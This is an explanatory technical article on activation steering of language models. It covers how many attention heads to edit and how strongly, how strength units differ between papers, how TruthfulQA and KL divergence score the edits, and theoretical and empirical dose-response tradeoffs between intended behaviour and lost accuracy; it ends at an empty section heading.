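# How Many Attention Heads to Edit and How Strongly: Effects and Side Effects

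## What editing an attention head means and how the results are scored

Activation steering techniques change how a language model behaves while it runs. They add a fixed vector to some of the intermediate numbers the model computes to predict the next word, and leave its weights unchanged. Some of these techniques add the vectors to the outputs of attention heads, small components of which a 7-billion-parameter model may have about a thousand. The researcher chooses how many heads to edit and how large to make the vectors. The edit has to be strong enough to have a measurable effect, but too strong an edit can make the model evasive or incoherent.

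The practice of editing attention heads grew from a method in *Inference-Time Intervention* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2023) that made LLaMA-family models answer questions more truthfully. Researchers have since varied many parts of the method, but they still choose how many heads to edit and how strongly.

### Heads, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. It turns each token into a vector and runs these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stack as a series of additions to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it back, so the residual stream at any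 depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

A layer's attention heads run in parallel and move information between positions, while its feed-forward network works on each position separately. At the current token, a head gives a weight to each token so far, extracts a short vector from each, and takes the weighted sum of those vectors. This sum is the head output, and it is often 64 or 128 numbers long. Because the residual stream is wider, a learned output matrix maps the head output to the full width before it is added to the stream.

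The usual description stacks all the head outputs of a layer into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting the matrix into one block per head gives the same answer. With z₁ to zₙ for the head outputs and W₁ to Wₙ for the blocks:

attention result = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + Wₙzₙ

Editing a single head is therefore a well-defined operation. Adding an offset v to z₁ changes the layer's attention output by exactly W₁v and leaves the contributions of the layer's other heads unchanged. Every later component then takes the altered residual stream as input, so the downstream effect is no longer simple.

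Many steering methods add an offset directly to the residual stream at some layer instead of editing heads. In LLaMA-7B, such a whole-layer edit can point in any direction in the stream's 4,096 dimensions, while an edit to one head is limited to the subspace of at most 128 dimensions that the head's block writes to. Evidence about one kind of edit therefore applies to the other only by analogy.

### The procedure of Inference-Time Intervention

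The method starts from question-answer pairs labeled true or false. Li and colleagues took theirs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. For a question about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the reference answers include the true answer "Nothing happens" and the false answer "You grow watermelons in your stomach". The researcher joins each question to each of its answers, runs the unedited model over the text, and records the output of every head at the last token, the only position where attention can cover the whole answer. In IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a notebook that rebuilds the method step by step, 797 questions yield 2,539 true pairs and 3,252 false ones.

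The next step is to find out which heads carry information about truth. For each head, the researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier (here logistic regression) that separates true pairs from false ones using only that head's output. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it needs 1,024 probes. Li and colleagues trained on four fifths of the pairs and measured accuracy on the remaining fifth, the validation set. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In IBM's run the best head reached 79.7% and the tenth best 76.2%, so accuracy falls slowly near the top of the ranking. High accuracy shows that a classifier can read truth from the head's output, but not that the model uses this information when it writes an answer.

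The researcher edits the K heads with the highest validation accuracy. For each head, the researcher subtracts the average output over the false pairs from the average output over the true pairs. The result is the difference-of-means direction, which Li and colleagues call the "mass mean shift". The probe's weights can also serve as the direction. The researcher then scales the direction to length one and measures the standard deviation of the head's unedited outputs along it.

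All this happens once, before the edited model answers anything. During generation, the program adds the offset to each chosen head at every new token. For one layer, the equation is:

x′ = x + Σₕ Wₕ (zₕ + α σₕ θₕ)

Here x is the residual stream as it enters the attention part of the layer, and x′ is the stream after it. The sum runs over all heads h in the layer, zₕ is the output of head h, and Wₕ is its block of the output matrix. The vector θₕ is the unit-length direction for that head, σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α is the strength, which is the same for the whole model. For every head outside the chosen K, θₕ is zero, so the edit adds nothing to that head's output.

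The factor σₕ expresses α in standard deviations, so an α of 1 moves a head's output by one standard deviation along its direction, whatever the head's natural scale. If that standard deviation is 0.2, an α of 15 adds a vector of length 3. IBM lists 48 heads and an α of 15 as the original defaults for LLaMA-7B. Fifteen standard deviations is far outside the normal range of these outputs.

The added term is the same for every prompt and at every word of the answer. Each block Wₕ maps a constant vector to another constant vector, so all the edits in a layer together add one fixed vector to the residual stream.

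### Why nobody can look up K and α

K is the number of heads edited, and α sets how far each one is pushed. Doubling α doubles every offset. Raising K adds heads whose probes were less accurate, so their directions separate true from false less cleanly. Li and colleagues said they had no theoretical argument for the best value of either, and found their values by trying combinations. A formula is hard to derive because probe accuracy ranks the heads without giving a cutoff below which they become useless, and because the effect of a push depends on how later layers process it.

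*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a theoretical analysis of difference-of-means steering, still described the choice of strength as "largely heuristic". *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) used Inference-Time Intervention on the top 48 heads as a baseline. The researchers tried six strengths from 0.5 to 3.0 and kept the one with the lowest calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) on validation data. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports a search over six values of K and five of α for each model, but its K is the number of heads used to build a steering vector, not the number that receive one.

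The unit of α also differs between papers. *LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) describes head edits in a common form that selects a set of K heads and replaces each head's output z with z + αv, where v is any offset, whether computed from averages or learned by training. Inference-Time Intervention is the case where v equals σθ. The strength of an edit depends on v as well as α, so an α of 15 in one paper can't be compared with an α of 3 in another without knowing what v is in each.

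### True, Info and the answer "I have no comment"

Researchers usually score these edits on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people would answer incorrectly because of a false belief. They tested a first batch on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without filtering them this way.

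Under the benchmark's definition, a claim is true only if it is literally true of the real world, so a horoscope's description of Libras counts as false. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so an answer that makes no claim also counts as truthful. An edited model that answered "I have no comment" to all 817 questions would score 100% on True, the share of truthful answers, compared with 94% for the human participant in the original study.

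A second score, Info, is the share of answers that are informative, meaning that they reduce the uncertainty the question raised. The model that answers only "no comment" scores zero on Info, so the product of the two shares, True\*Info, is also zero.

Lin and colleagues saw a milder form of this without any editing. With a standard prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 20.4% of the questions. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised this to 58.1%, but informative answers fell from 97.6% to 63.3%. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so most of the apparent gain in truthfulness came from noncommittal answers. Head edits carry the same risk, and the prompt that Li and colleagues used adds to it because it includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. An offset could then raise the truthfulness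 score just by making that reply somewhat more likely.

For the truth-encouraging prompt, multiplying the share of true answers by the share of informative ones gives 36.8%, but only 21.4% of the answers were both. The product is higher because evasive answers are true but uninformative, so the two qualities tend to fall on different answers. Lin and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the two scores for each answer before averaging. Scores computed these two ways are not comparable, and the product of shares overstates the performance of a model that is evasive on some questions and wrong on the rest.

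Human readers did the original scoring. To save labour, Lin and colleagues also trained one version of GPT-3 to judge truth and another to judge informativeness. They report that the truth judge agreed with human verdicts 90 to 96% of the time on models whose answers it had not seen in training, though their detailed results go as low as about 80%, for GPT-3 with a "long-form" prompt. Both judges were less reliable on long answers. The truth judge often marked qualified or indirect ones as false, and the informativeness judge was strongly biased towards calling longer answers informative. An edit that changes the length of a model's answers could therefore shift both scores without changing the facts stored in the model.

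Lin and colleagues meant TruthfulQA for models that had not been tuned on its questions in any way. Inference-Time Intervention uses TruthfulQA answers to choose its heads and directions, so its scores should be reported separately from published scores for unmodified models.

### Multiple-choice scores

Generated answers take a lot of work to judge, so researchers also report two scores that need no judge. Both use the probability the model assigns to each reference answer, given the question. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the one designated correct answer a higher probability than every false one. MC2 is the true answers' share of the total probability assigned to all the true and false reference answers.

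Suppose a question has two true answers, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and two false ones, with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.03. MC2 is 0.03 out of 0.10, or 0.30. MC1 is zero because the most probable answer is false. If an edit raises the probability of each true answer by 0.01 and doesn't change the false ones, MC2 rises to 0.42 and MC1 stays at zero. The scores also depend on how they are computed. IBM divides each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens to avoid favouring short answers, whereas the original score used the plain likelihood.

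The answer sets also have a flaw. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the question. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), who were among the people behind the benchmark and its revision, replied in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that pairs one true answer with one similar false one. Models performed much the same on both versions, so they concluded that older results were probably sound. They worried more about the now common practice of showing a model all the options at once, which lets it pick the odd one out. Models can't do this on the scores used for head edits, which rate each answer separately. But a direction computed from the same reference answers might still reflect patterns in how true answers are worded, and MC1 and MC2 would then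 rise because of wording rather than truthfulness.

Neither score uses text generated by the model, so a model can still rank the reference answers well even if it would reply "I have no comment" to everything or start producing gibberish after ten words.

### Cross-entropy, KL divergence and the dose-response curve

To see what else an edit has changed, Li and colleagues ran the edited model over ordinary web text and computed two further quantities. Cross-entropy measures how well the model predicts text that already exists. At each position one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and cross-entropy is the average of the negative logarithms:

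cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σₜ ln p(actual token at position t)

N is the number of tokens. A lower score is better, and a rise after the edit means the model has become worse at predicting normal prose.

KL divergence compares the edited model with the original instead of with the text. If the original gives each possible next token w the probability p(w) and the edited model gives it q(w), then:

KL = Σ q(w) ln( q(w) / p(w) )

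KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Swapping p and q generally changes the result, so a careful report states the order. KL can detect changes that cross-entropy misses. Suppose the original model gives 0.5 to the token that actually follows, 0.4 to a second token and 0.1 to a third, and the edit swaps the last two probabilities. Cross-entropy stays the same, while KL rises from 0 to about 0.42. However, a high KL shows only that the model has changed, because it includes both the intended change and the damage.

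A side effect is any change in the model's output other than the one the edit was meant to produce. More frequent refusals, for example, are a side effect if the edit was meant to make the model more truthful, but not if it was meant to make the model more cautious. Li and colleagues expected any shift in a head's output to cause some distortion, because the output carries information besides truth, and moving it along one direction disturbs that information too.

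A dose-response curve plots a measured outcome against the dose, meaning the combined size of the edit. In practice the horizontal axis is often α with K held fixed, or K with α held fixed, and each outcome has its own curve. True may still be rising where Info has begun to fall. A score at a single setting hides this, and a single slope can too. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) discusses a published "steerability" score, the slope of a straight line fitted to such a curve, and warns that ratios of slopes depend on the dose and break down once the response reaches a ceiling.

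Side effects can also distort the curve for the intended effect. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) describes injecting vectors for gratitude and for lack of control into a model's activations, then having the model fill in questionnaires. As the injections got stronger, the targeted measure moved steadily, but a program could read fewer and fewer of the answers. At the highest strength, the curve describes only the answers that were still readable.

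## Putting the number of heads and the strength on one scale

Two dose-response curves can be compared only if their horizontal axes measure the same quantity, and plotting α alone usually doesn't ensure that. *Inference-Time Intervention* settled on α = 15 for 48 heads of LLaMA-7B. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) got its best True\*Info score on LLaMA2-7B-Chat with α = 60 for 18 heads. The two α values multiply different vectors, so the second edit is not necessarily four times as strong per head.

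### What α multiplies

The original method measures α in standard deviations of each head's outputs. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* used a baseline with the same name that leaves out the standard deviation, so α = 3 adds a vector of length 3 to every chosen head, however much that head's outputs normally vary. This equals α = 15 in the original method for a head with a standard deviation of 0.2, but only α = 3, a fifth as much, for a head with a standard deviation of 1.

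Cheng and colleagues instead leave the probe's weight vector at its trained length and multiply it by α. That length depends on the scale of the data. If a head's outputs were ten times larger, an unpenalised logistic regression would learn weights ten times smaller, so the head would get a shorter offset, whereas multiplying by the standard deviation would give it a longer one. They also scale α by the estimated probability that the answer is going wrong, so α = 60 at a probability of 0.5 multiplies the weights by 30. They searched for α between 40 and 80, or between 25 and 55 for a variant that uses the raw difference between the two class averages.

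The trained offsets of Yin and colleagues have no α at all, because training sets their length and direction together.

Offsets of the same length can require different values of α, depending on how α is defined. Suppose a head's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, its true and false averages lie 0.25 apart, and its probe's weight vector has length 0.5. To add an offset of length 3, a researcher would set α to 15 if it is measured in standard deviations, 3 if it multiplies a unit vector, 12 if it multiplies the raw difference of means, or 6 if it multiplies the raw probe weights.

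Whole-layer edits have no common unit either:

- Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, multiplied a unit vector taken from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into separate features.
- *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately kept the raw length of the difference of means.
- *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* describes a probe direction scaled so that one unit of α equals the gap between the honest and dishonest averages along it.
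- Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, rescaled the directions for seven behaviours to their average length in each layer. This makes α comparable between behaviours within a layer, but not between layers.
- *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expressed α as a fraction of the length of the activation at each token.

| Source | Kind of edit | What α multiplies | α used or searched |
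|---|---|---|---|
| *Inference-Time Intervention* | Heads | Unit direction × standard deviation | 15 |
| *CORAL* baseline | Heads | Unit direction | 0.5 to 3 |
| Cheng and colleagues, main method | Heads | Raw probe weights × probability of error | 40 to 80 |
| Cheng and colleagues, variant | Heads | Raw difference of means × probability of error | 25 to 55 |
| Yin and colleagues | Heads | Nothing: training sets the offset | None |
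| Louapre | Whole layer | Unit direction | 8.5 |
| Raj | Whole layer | Direction rescaled to the layer's average length | −2 to 2 |
| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* | Whole layer | Unit direction × length of the token's activation | 0 to 1 |

Some steering methods don't add a vector, so they have no equivalent of α. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* compared its method with three of these. One rotates the activation by a chosen angle, and the other two blend the original activation with an altered copy, using a chosen weight.

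### The total edit to one layer

A common scale for head edits has to measure what reaches the residual stream. Multiplying out the equation for Inference-Time Intervention in the previous section separates the ordinary attention result, Σ Wₕzₕ, from the total edit to the layer, a sum over the chosen heads:

Δ = α Σ σₕ Wₕ θₕ

Since Δ is the same for every prompt and token, a researcher can compute it once and store it as a bias, a constant vector that the layer adds after applying its output matrix. Li and colleagues give this formula and published a Llama 2 7B model with the edit built in. Another published version, zhengxuanzenwu's *intervenable_honest_llama2_chat_7B*, stores the edit to one layer's attention output in a 10.1 kB file. A vector with 4,096 values, one for each dimension of the model's residual stream, takes up about 8.2 kB at two bytes per value, so the file holds little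 besides the vector.

Because the model adds only one vector per layer, editing more heads in a layer doesn't increase the compute needed to run the edit. The same formula works for other offsets, such as raw probe weights or trained vectors, with the offset replacing σₕθₕ. A strength that changes during generation can't be stored this way, because Δ would no longer be constant.

The stored version can also differ slightly from the live one. A bias acts at every token position, including those in the prompt, but a steering program may edit only the newest token. Later tokens can attend to the altered prompt, so the two versions may give different answers even with identical vectors.

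Two edits that produce the same Δ in every layer at the same positions are the same edit, even if their reported values of K and α differ.

### How the total grows with the number of heads

Write uₕ = σₕWₕθₕ for what head h contributes at α = 1, and suppose that all K chosen heads are in one layer and contribute vectors of the same length s. The squared length of the total is:

‖Δ‖² = α² (Σ ‖uₕ‖² + Σ uₕ·u_g)

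The second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different heads h and g, and its value depends on how the contributions point. If they are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), every product is zero and ‖Δ‖ = αs√K. If they all point the same way, ‖Δ‖ = αsK. Between these extremes, with an average cosine of c between pairs:

‖Δ‖ = αs √(K + K(K − 1)c)

Li and colleagues compared an edit to 48 heads at α = 20 with an edit to all 1,024 heads of LLaMA-7B at α = 5. As a rough calculation, treat each edit as if all its heads wrote to the same place, and set s to 1:

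| Setting | Orthogonal | Average cosine of 0.1 | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 heads, α = 20 | 139 | 331 | 960 |
| 1,024 heads, α = 5 | 160 | 1,626 | 5,120 |

The all-head edit is only 15% larger under the orthogonal rule, because cutting α to a quarter nearly offsets having 21 times as many heads, but it is more than five times as large under the aligned rule. An average cosine of just 0.1 between offsets raises the ratio to 4.9. Offsets meant to produce the same behaviour may well share part of their direction, even though random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are close to orthogonal. The cosines have to be measured to determine how much adding heads increases the dose.

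The calculation assumes that the heads have equal standard deviations and that every block of the output matrix stretches its input equally, but real heads differ in both respects.

It also doesn't account for the 1,024 heads being spread over 32 layers. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* analyses whole-layer edits and splits their effect on the output into the added vector, which the residual stream carries forward, and a remainder produced by the model's response to that vector. Vectors added in different layers therefore accumulate, but the layers between them have already responded to the earlier edits when a later one is applied.

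The spread over layers can reverse which edit looks larger. If the 48 heads were spread evenly over 16 layers, three to a layer, each of those layers would receive 20√3, or about 35, under the orthogonal rule. The all-head edit changes all 32 heads in every layer and adds 5√32, or about 28, to each layer. The 48-head edit would then be larger in each layer it changes, even though its total is smaller.

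The length of an edit also doesn't predict its effect well if its direction is unknown. Both rules give the all-head edit the larger length, yet in the experiment it changed the model's next-token probabilities less, with a KL divergence of 0.08 compared with 0.27 for the edit to fewer heads. This is possibly because many of the extra heads had probes no better than chance. The method still scales their directions to length one, so a head that carries almost no information about truth gets a full-sized push in a nearly arbitrary direction. Such pushes seem to have little effect. Li and colleagues moved heads 20 standard deviations along random directions and measured a KL divergence of only 0.02.

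Raj found something similar for whole-layer edits. Learned directions shifted the probability of the targeted answers by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of the same length barely shifted it.

### K as a share of all heads

The same K is a different share of the heads in models of different sizes. In the experiments of Yin and colleagues, 48 heads made up 3% of the heads in Llama 2-13B but about 10% of those in Gemma-7B. In LLaMA-7B, 48 heads are 4.7% of the total. Reporting the percentage next to K shows readers how selective an edit is.

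Even equal percentages don't guarantee edits of equal size, because heads differ in width. At the 10% setting, Yin and colleagues trained about 12,000 numbers for both 48 heads of Gemma-7B and 96 heads of Llama 2-7B. Each Gemma head has 256 numbers, twice as many as a Llama head.

### The edit as a share of the activation norm

The length of Δ also needs a reference, because a vector of length 10 may be a large disturbance in one model and negligible in another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a study of whole-layer edits, measured average residual-stream norms at the steered layer of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model, so it used coefficients of up to 1,000, 400 and 10 on unit vectors. These maximums are about 0.63, 0.52 and 0.29 of the respective norms. The Qwen and Llama maximums therefore differ by a factor of 100 in absolute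 size, but by a factor of about two relative to the norm.

Raj defines this fraction as the relative strength η:

η = ‖added vector‖ / average norm of the unedited residual stream at that layer

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends the same kind of scaling, because residual norms grow with model size while researchers usually report coefficients in raw units. In Raj's experiments on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the edited models' loss on Wikipedia text rose with η (rank correlation 0.819). Raj edited one layer at a time and chose edits that kept losses on three other benchmarks small, so the correlation shows that η is informative across models but doesn't establish a safe value for head edits.

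Louapre's experiment gives a sense of how large a useful whole-layer edit can be. Louapre tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct bring the Eiffel Tower into its answers by adding one feature's vector at layer 15. In this model, the typical activation norm at each layer was close to the layer number, so at layer 15 it was about 15. The best balance between mentioning the tower, following instructions and writing fluently came at a strength of α = 8.5, about half the typical norm. Adding a vector half as long as the activation and at right angles to it makes the activation only about 12% longer but turns it by about 27 degrees.

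This result comes from one feature in one model, and Louapre describes the score used to choose α as very noisy. Still, the experiment shows that a steering strength can fail to carry over to another model even when its unit is given. Anthropic had reported steering its own, much larger model at 5 to 10 times a feature's highest observed activation. For the Eiffel Tower feature, that rule would give an α of about 25 to 50, but Louapre found that values above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

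For a head edit, the equivalent of η is ‖Δ‖ divided by the residual norm at each layer. Half the norm is not a sensible target for each layer, because a 48-head edit can act in many layers at once and its effects accumulate. One could also divide each offset by the typical norm of its head's output. That ratio measures how unusual the edited head's output has become, but not how much of the change reaches the rest of the model.

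The reference norm also depends on which tokens are measured. In *Steering grids*, the Qwen model's average of 1,577 came from prompt tokens, while the tokens it generated had an average norm of about 840. A coefficient of 1,000 is therefore 63% of the average norm on the prompt and 119% on the answer.

### What a paper must report

To reproduce a dose, a reader must rebuild Δ for every layer, which requires the list of edited heads, the formula for the offset, and the length of each offset before and after multiplication by α. The paper should specify whether the researchers normalised the direction, which examples and token positions they used to compute it, and whether any standard deviation came from those same examples. It should also specify whether the program adds the offset before or after the output matrix, and whether the program edits the prompt, the answer or only the newest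 token. If the strength varies during generation, the paper should give the rule for varying it.

To allow comparison with other models, the paper should report K as a share of all heads and ‖Δ‖ as a share of the residual norm in each edited layer, and state the text and token positions used to measure that norm. When the edit is constant, the simplest safeguard is to publish the vectors themselves. For LLaMA-7B, one vector for each of the 32 layers would take up about 260 kB in total.

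## Why gains come first and damage later

Theory predicts that for small edits, the intended effect grows in proportion to α, while the overall disturbance to the model's predictions grows in proportion to α². Halving a small α therefore halves the benefit but removes three quarters of the disturbance. At larger values of α, the benefit levels off because a probability can't exceed 1, while the damage keeps growing. The experiments behind this theory edited the residual stream, not individual heads.

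### The arithmetic of a small push

A transformer's last step turns the final residual vector into one number per token, the token's logit. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total to get probabilities. Suppose an edit adds α·m(w) to the logit of each token w. If p(w) is the token's original probability, its new probability is:

q(w) = p(w) e^(α m(w)) / Σ p(v) e^(α m(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v. For small α, the change is approximately:

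q(w) − p(w) ≈ α p(w) (m(w) − m̄)

Here m̄ is the average of m over all tokens, weighted by their original probabilities. A token gains if the edit raises its logit by more than the average, and doubling α doubles the gain.

KL divergence behaves differently. It is zero for the unedited model and can never be negative, so its curve must be flat at α = 0, since any slope there would take it below zero on one side. The terms in α cancel, and the first one left is:

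KL ≈ (α²/2) × variance of m

The variance also uses the original probabilities as weights. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for vectors added to the final hidden state, just before the output matrix.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.2 and the edit adds α to its logit only. At α = 0.1, its probability rises by 0.016 and the KL divergence is 0.0008. At α = 0.2, its probability rises by 0.034 and the KL divergence is 0.0035. Doubling α therefore roughly doubles the gain and quadruples the KL divergence.

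The variance also explains why two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. A vector that raised every logit equally would have no effect on the probabilities, however long it was. A vector disturbs the model most when it changes the logits of likely tokens by different amounts. Small divergences also add up, because the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. At 0.0035 per token, a 300-token response would total about 1.

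The approximation is accurate only for small pushes. For large ones, Entesari and colleagues show that the true divergence can be above or below it. In the example, all of the KL divergence comes from the intended change, so none of it is damage. On an unrelated question, the probability of the correct answer may also rise or fall in proportion to α. The average damage is quadratic in α only if these increases and decreases cancel across questions.

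### A lower bound on the desired behaviour

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) turned this reasoning into two theorems. In their setup, the edit adds a unit vector, multiplied by a strength r, to each layer in a range. They score behaviour on a prompt as the probability of a desired answer minus that of an undesired one, so the score B runs from −1 to +1.

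The first theorem needs two assumptions. One is that the final hidden vector moves by a distance λr, in proportion to the strength. The other is linear separability. Every token has its own row in the output matrix, and along the direction in which the hidden vector moves, the rows for all desired answers must lie beyond the rows for all undesired ones by at least a margin Δ. Each unit of r then multiplies the odds of a desired answer by at least a fixed factor, which gives the bound:

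B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

B₀ is the score without the edit. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1 and is nearly straight in the middle. The proof gives a slope of Δλ/2 inside the tanh, half of what the theorem states, but the shape is the same. A large enough r pushes the score arbitrarily close to +1, so Wolf and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee of alignment even against adversarial prompts. The guarantee depends on the separability assumption. If that assumption is relaxed to allow some answers to fall on the wrong side, the guarantee holds only up to a maximum strength.

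Because the curve is S-shaped, a behaviour that a model almost never shows needs a larger dose to produce a visible gain, and damage can appear first. If each unit of dose multiplies the odds by e, a behaviour that starts at 25% reaches 48% after one unit. One that starts at 1% is still below 3% after one unit and needs about 4.6 units to reach 50%.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found independent evidence that steering multiplies the odds. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, and steered it towards five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. They also varied the number of example exchanges in the prompt. Their formula assumes that steering and examples each add to the log of the odds. For steering strengths left out of the fitting,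 its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so the researchers didn't have to score long or broken text.

### An upper bound on helpfulness

Wolf and colleagues define helpfulness as the probability of the correct answer to a question unrelated to the edit. Their key assumption is that the edit randomly raises or lowers the logits of the most likely answers to such a question, regardless of which one is correct. Some wrong answers then become more likely relative to the correct answer, and others become less likely.

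These changes don't cancel exactly, because exponentials grow faster than they shrink. If one wrong answer's logit rises by x relative to the correct one and another's falls by x, their combined weight changes from 2 to eˣ + e⁻ˣ, which is about 2 + x². The wrong answers gain weight overall, in proportion to the square of the push. With P₀ for the original probability of the correct answer, the theorem is:

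P(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · t · (1 − ε) · (1 + (λσβ)² r²/2))

σ is the spread of the random pushes, and β is a positive factor that depends on the question. The bound covers only the T most likely tokens, and ε is the total probability of all other tokens. The factor t lies between 0 and 1 and measures how tight the bound is. Near r = 0, the bound falls quadratically with r, and at large r it shrinks towards zero as 1/r².

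The theorem doesn't hold when the random pushes make the correct answer gain on every rival or lose ground to every rival, which happens with probability 2/T. The bound therefore applies with a probability of 80% when there are ten likely tokens, but only 50% when there are four answer options. Averaged over many questions with N options each, accuracy at very large strengths tends towards a ceiling of 1/N, the accuracy of random guessing.

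This bound also doesn't prove that small edits do harm. Wolf and colleagues obtain values of t no higher than 0.5, so the bound starts above the model's true accuracy. If P₀ is 0.9, t is 0.5 and ε is zero, the bound is about 0.95 at r = 0 and doesn't drop below 0.9 until (λσβ)²r²/2 exceeds 1. If λσβ is 0.5, that happens at a strength of about 2.8. Below that strength, the evidence for a quadratic decline comes from the experiments.

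### Testing the assumptions

Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B, which had no safety training, towards harmless and non-racist answers, and its chat version towards harmful and racist ones. They computed each direction from 128 pairs of contrasting texts and edited about 20 layers for racism and 9 for harmfulness. In both models, the behaviour score followed a tanh-like curve and had changed from negative to positive by r = 2.5.

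The curve for harmful instructions is smooth for a different reason than the one in the theorem. The researchers always took the model's most likely next token, so the response to a single instruction switches abruptly at some strength. Averaging over 100 instructions that switched at different strengths produced the gradual rise.

The steered models were tested for helpfulness on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, in international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science. The probability of the correct answer was highest near r = 0 and fell along a roughly parabolic curve. At r = 2.5 the loss was still moderate. The chat model's scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had the same shape, so the pattern extends to answers many tokens long.

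The researchers could also estimate the constants by fitting the theorems' curves to the scores or by directly measuring the edit's effect on the logits.

| Constant | Fitted to the scores | Measured from the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Δλ (gain in behaviour) | 0.5 to 3 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| λσβ (loss of helpfulness) | 0.33 to 0.66 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

The mismatches don't contradict the theorems, because behaviour improved faster than its lower bound required and helpfulness fell faster than its upper bound required. But forecasts of the actual curves from direct measurement would have been poor, especially for behaviour. Wolf and colleagues attribute that gap to their estimate of Δλ, a single value that had to hold over the whole range of strengths, even though most of the change in behaviour happened in a narrow part of it.

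The randomness assumption held up fairly well. For each knowledge question, the researchers took the ten most likely tokens, which typically held over 90% of the probability, and measured how far the edit moved each token's logit relative to the correct answer's. The shifts were approximately normally distributed, and their spread grew linearly with r, by about 0.5 per unit in the chat model and 0.1 to 0.2 in the other.

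The test of separability was weaker. It used only three harmful instructions for each model and compared the centres of the two groups of answers, although the theorem requires every desired answer to be separated from every undesired one. The researchers also picked the answers in each group from the 40 most likely tokens with and without steering. Because steering determined each token's group, some separation was almost certain.

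### A worked inverted U

Treating the two bounds as equalities lets us combine them into one curve. Suppose the behaviour score B starts at −0.5, the slope inside the tanh is 0.5, the initial accuracy is 0.9, and the quadratic coefficient (λσβ)²/2 is 0.5. Suppose also that t = 1 and ε = 0, so that the accuracy curve starts at its true value. The probability of the desired behaviour is (B + 1)/2, and multiplying it by the accuracy gives a combined measure.

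| Dose r | Behaviour score | Probability of desired behaviour | Accuracy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The first unit of dose raises the probability of the desired behaviour by about 0.23 and lowers accuracy by 0.04. Raising the dose from 2.5 to 4 adds only 0.15 to that probability and lowers accuracy by 0.19. The product of probability and accuracy peaks at a dose of about 2.5, and by a dose of 8 it is lower than with no edit. Li and colleagues measured this kind of inverted U for head edits on TruthfulQA.

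The peak's position depends heavily on the constants. In the next table, each row after the first changes one constant and keeps the others the same.

| Change | Dose at the peak | Product at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| Quadratic coefficient of 0.125 | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| Initial accuracy of 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.19 |
| Desired behaviour starts at 1% | 5.9 | 0.26 |

A coefficient of 0.125 corresponds to λσβ = 0.5, in the middle of the range that Wolf and colleagues fitted, so the original example exaggerates the damage somewhat. The third row shows that an edit can be the right strength for questions the model answers confidently but too strong for hard ones.

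The numbers in this illustration don't predict any real model's scores. The product of a lower bound and an upper bound is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that good behaviour and correct answers are independent. True\*Info has the same weakness when researchers multiply the two shares.

### How single tokens rise and fall

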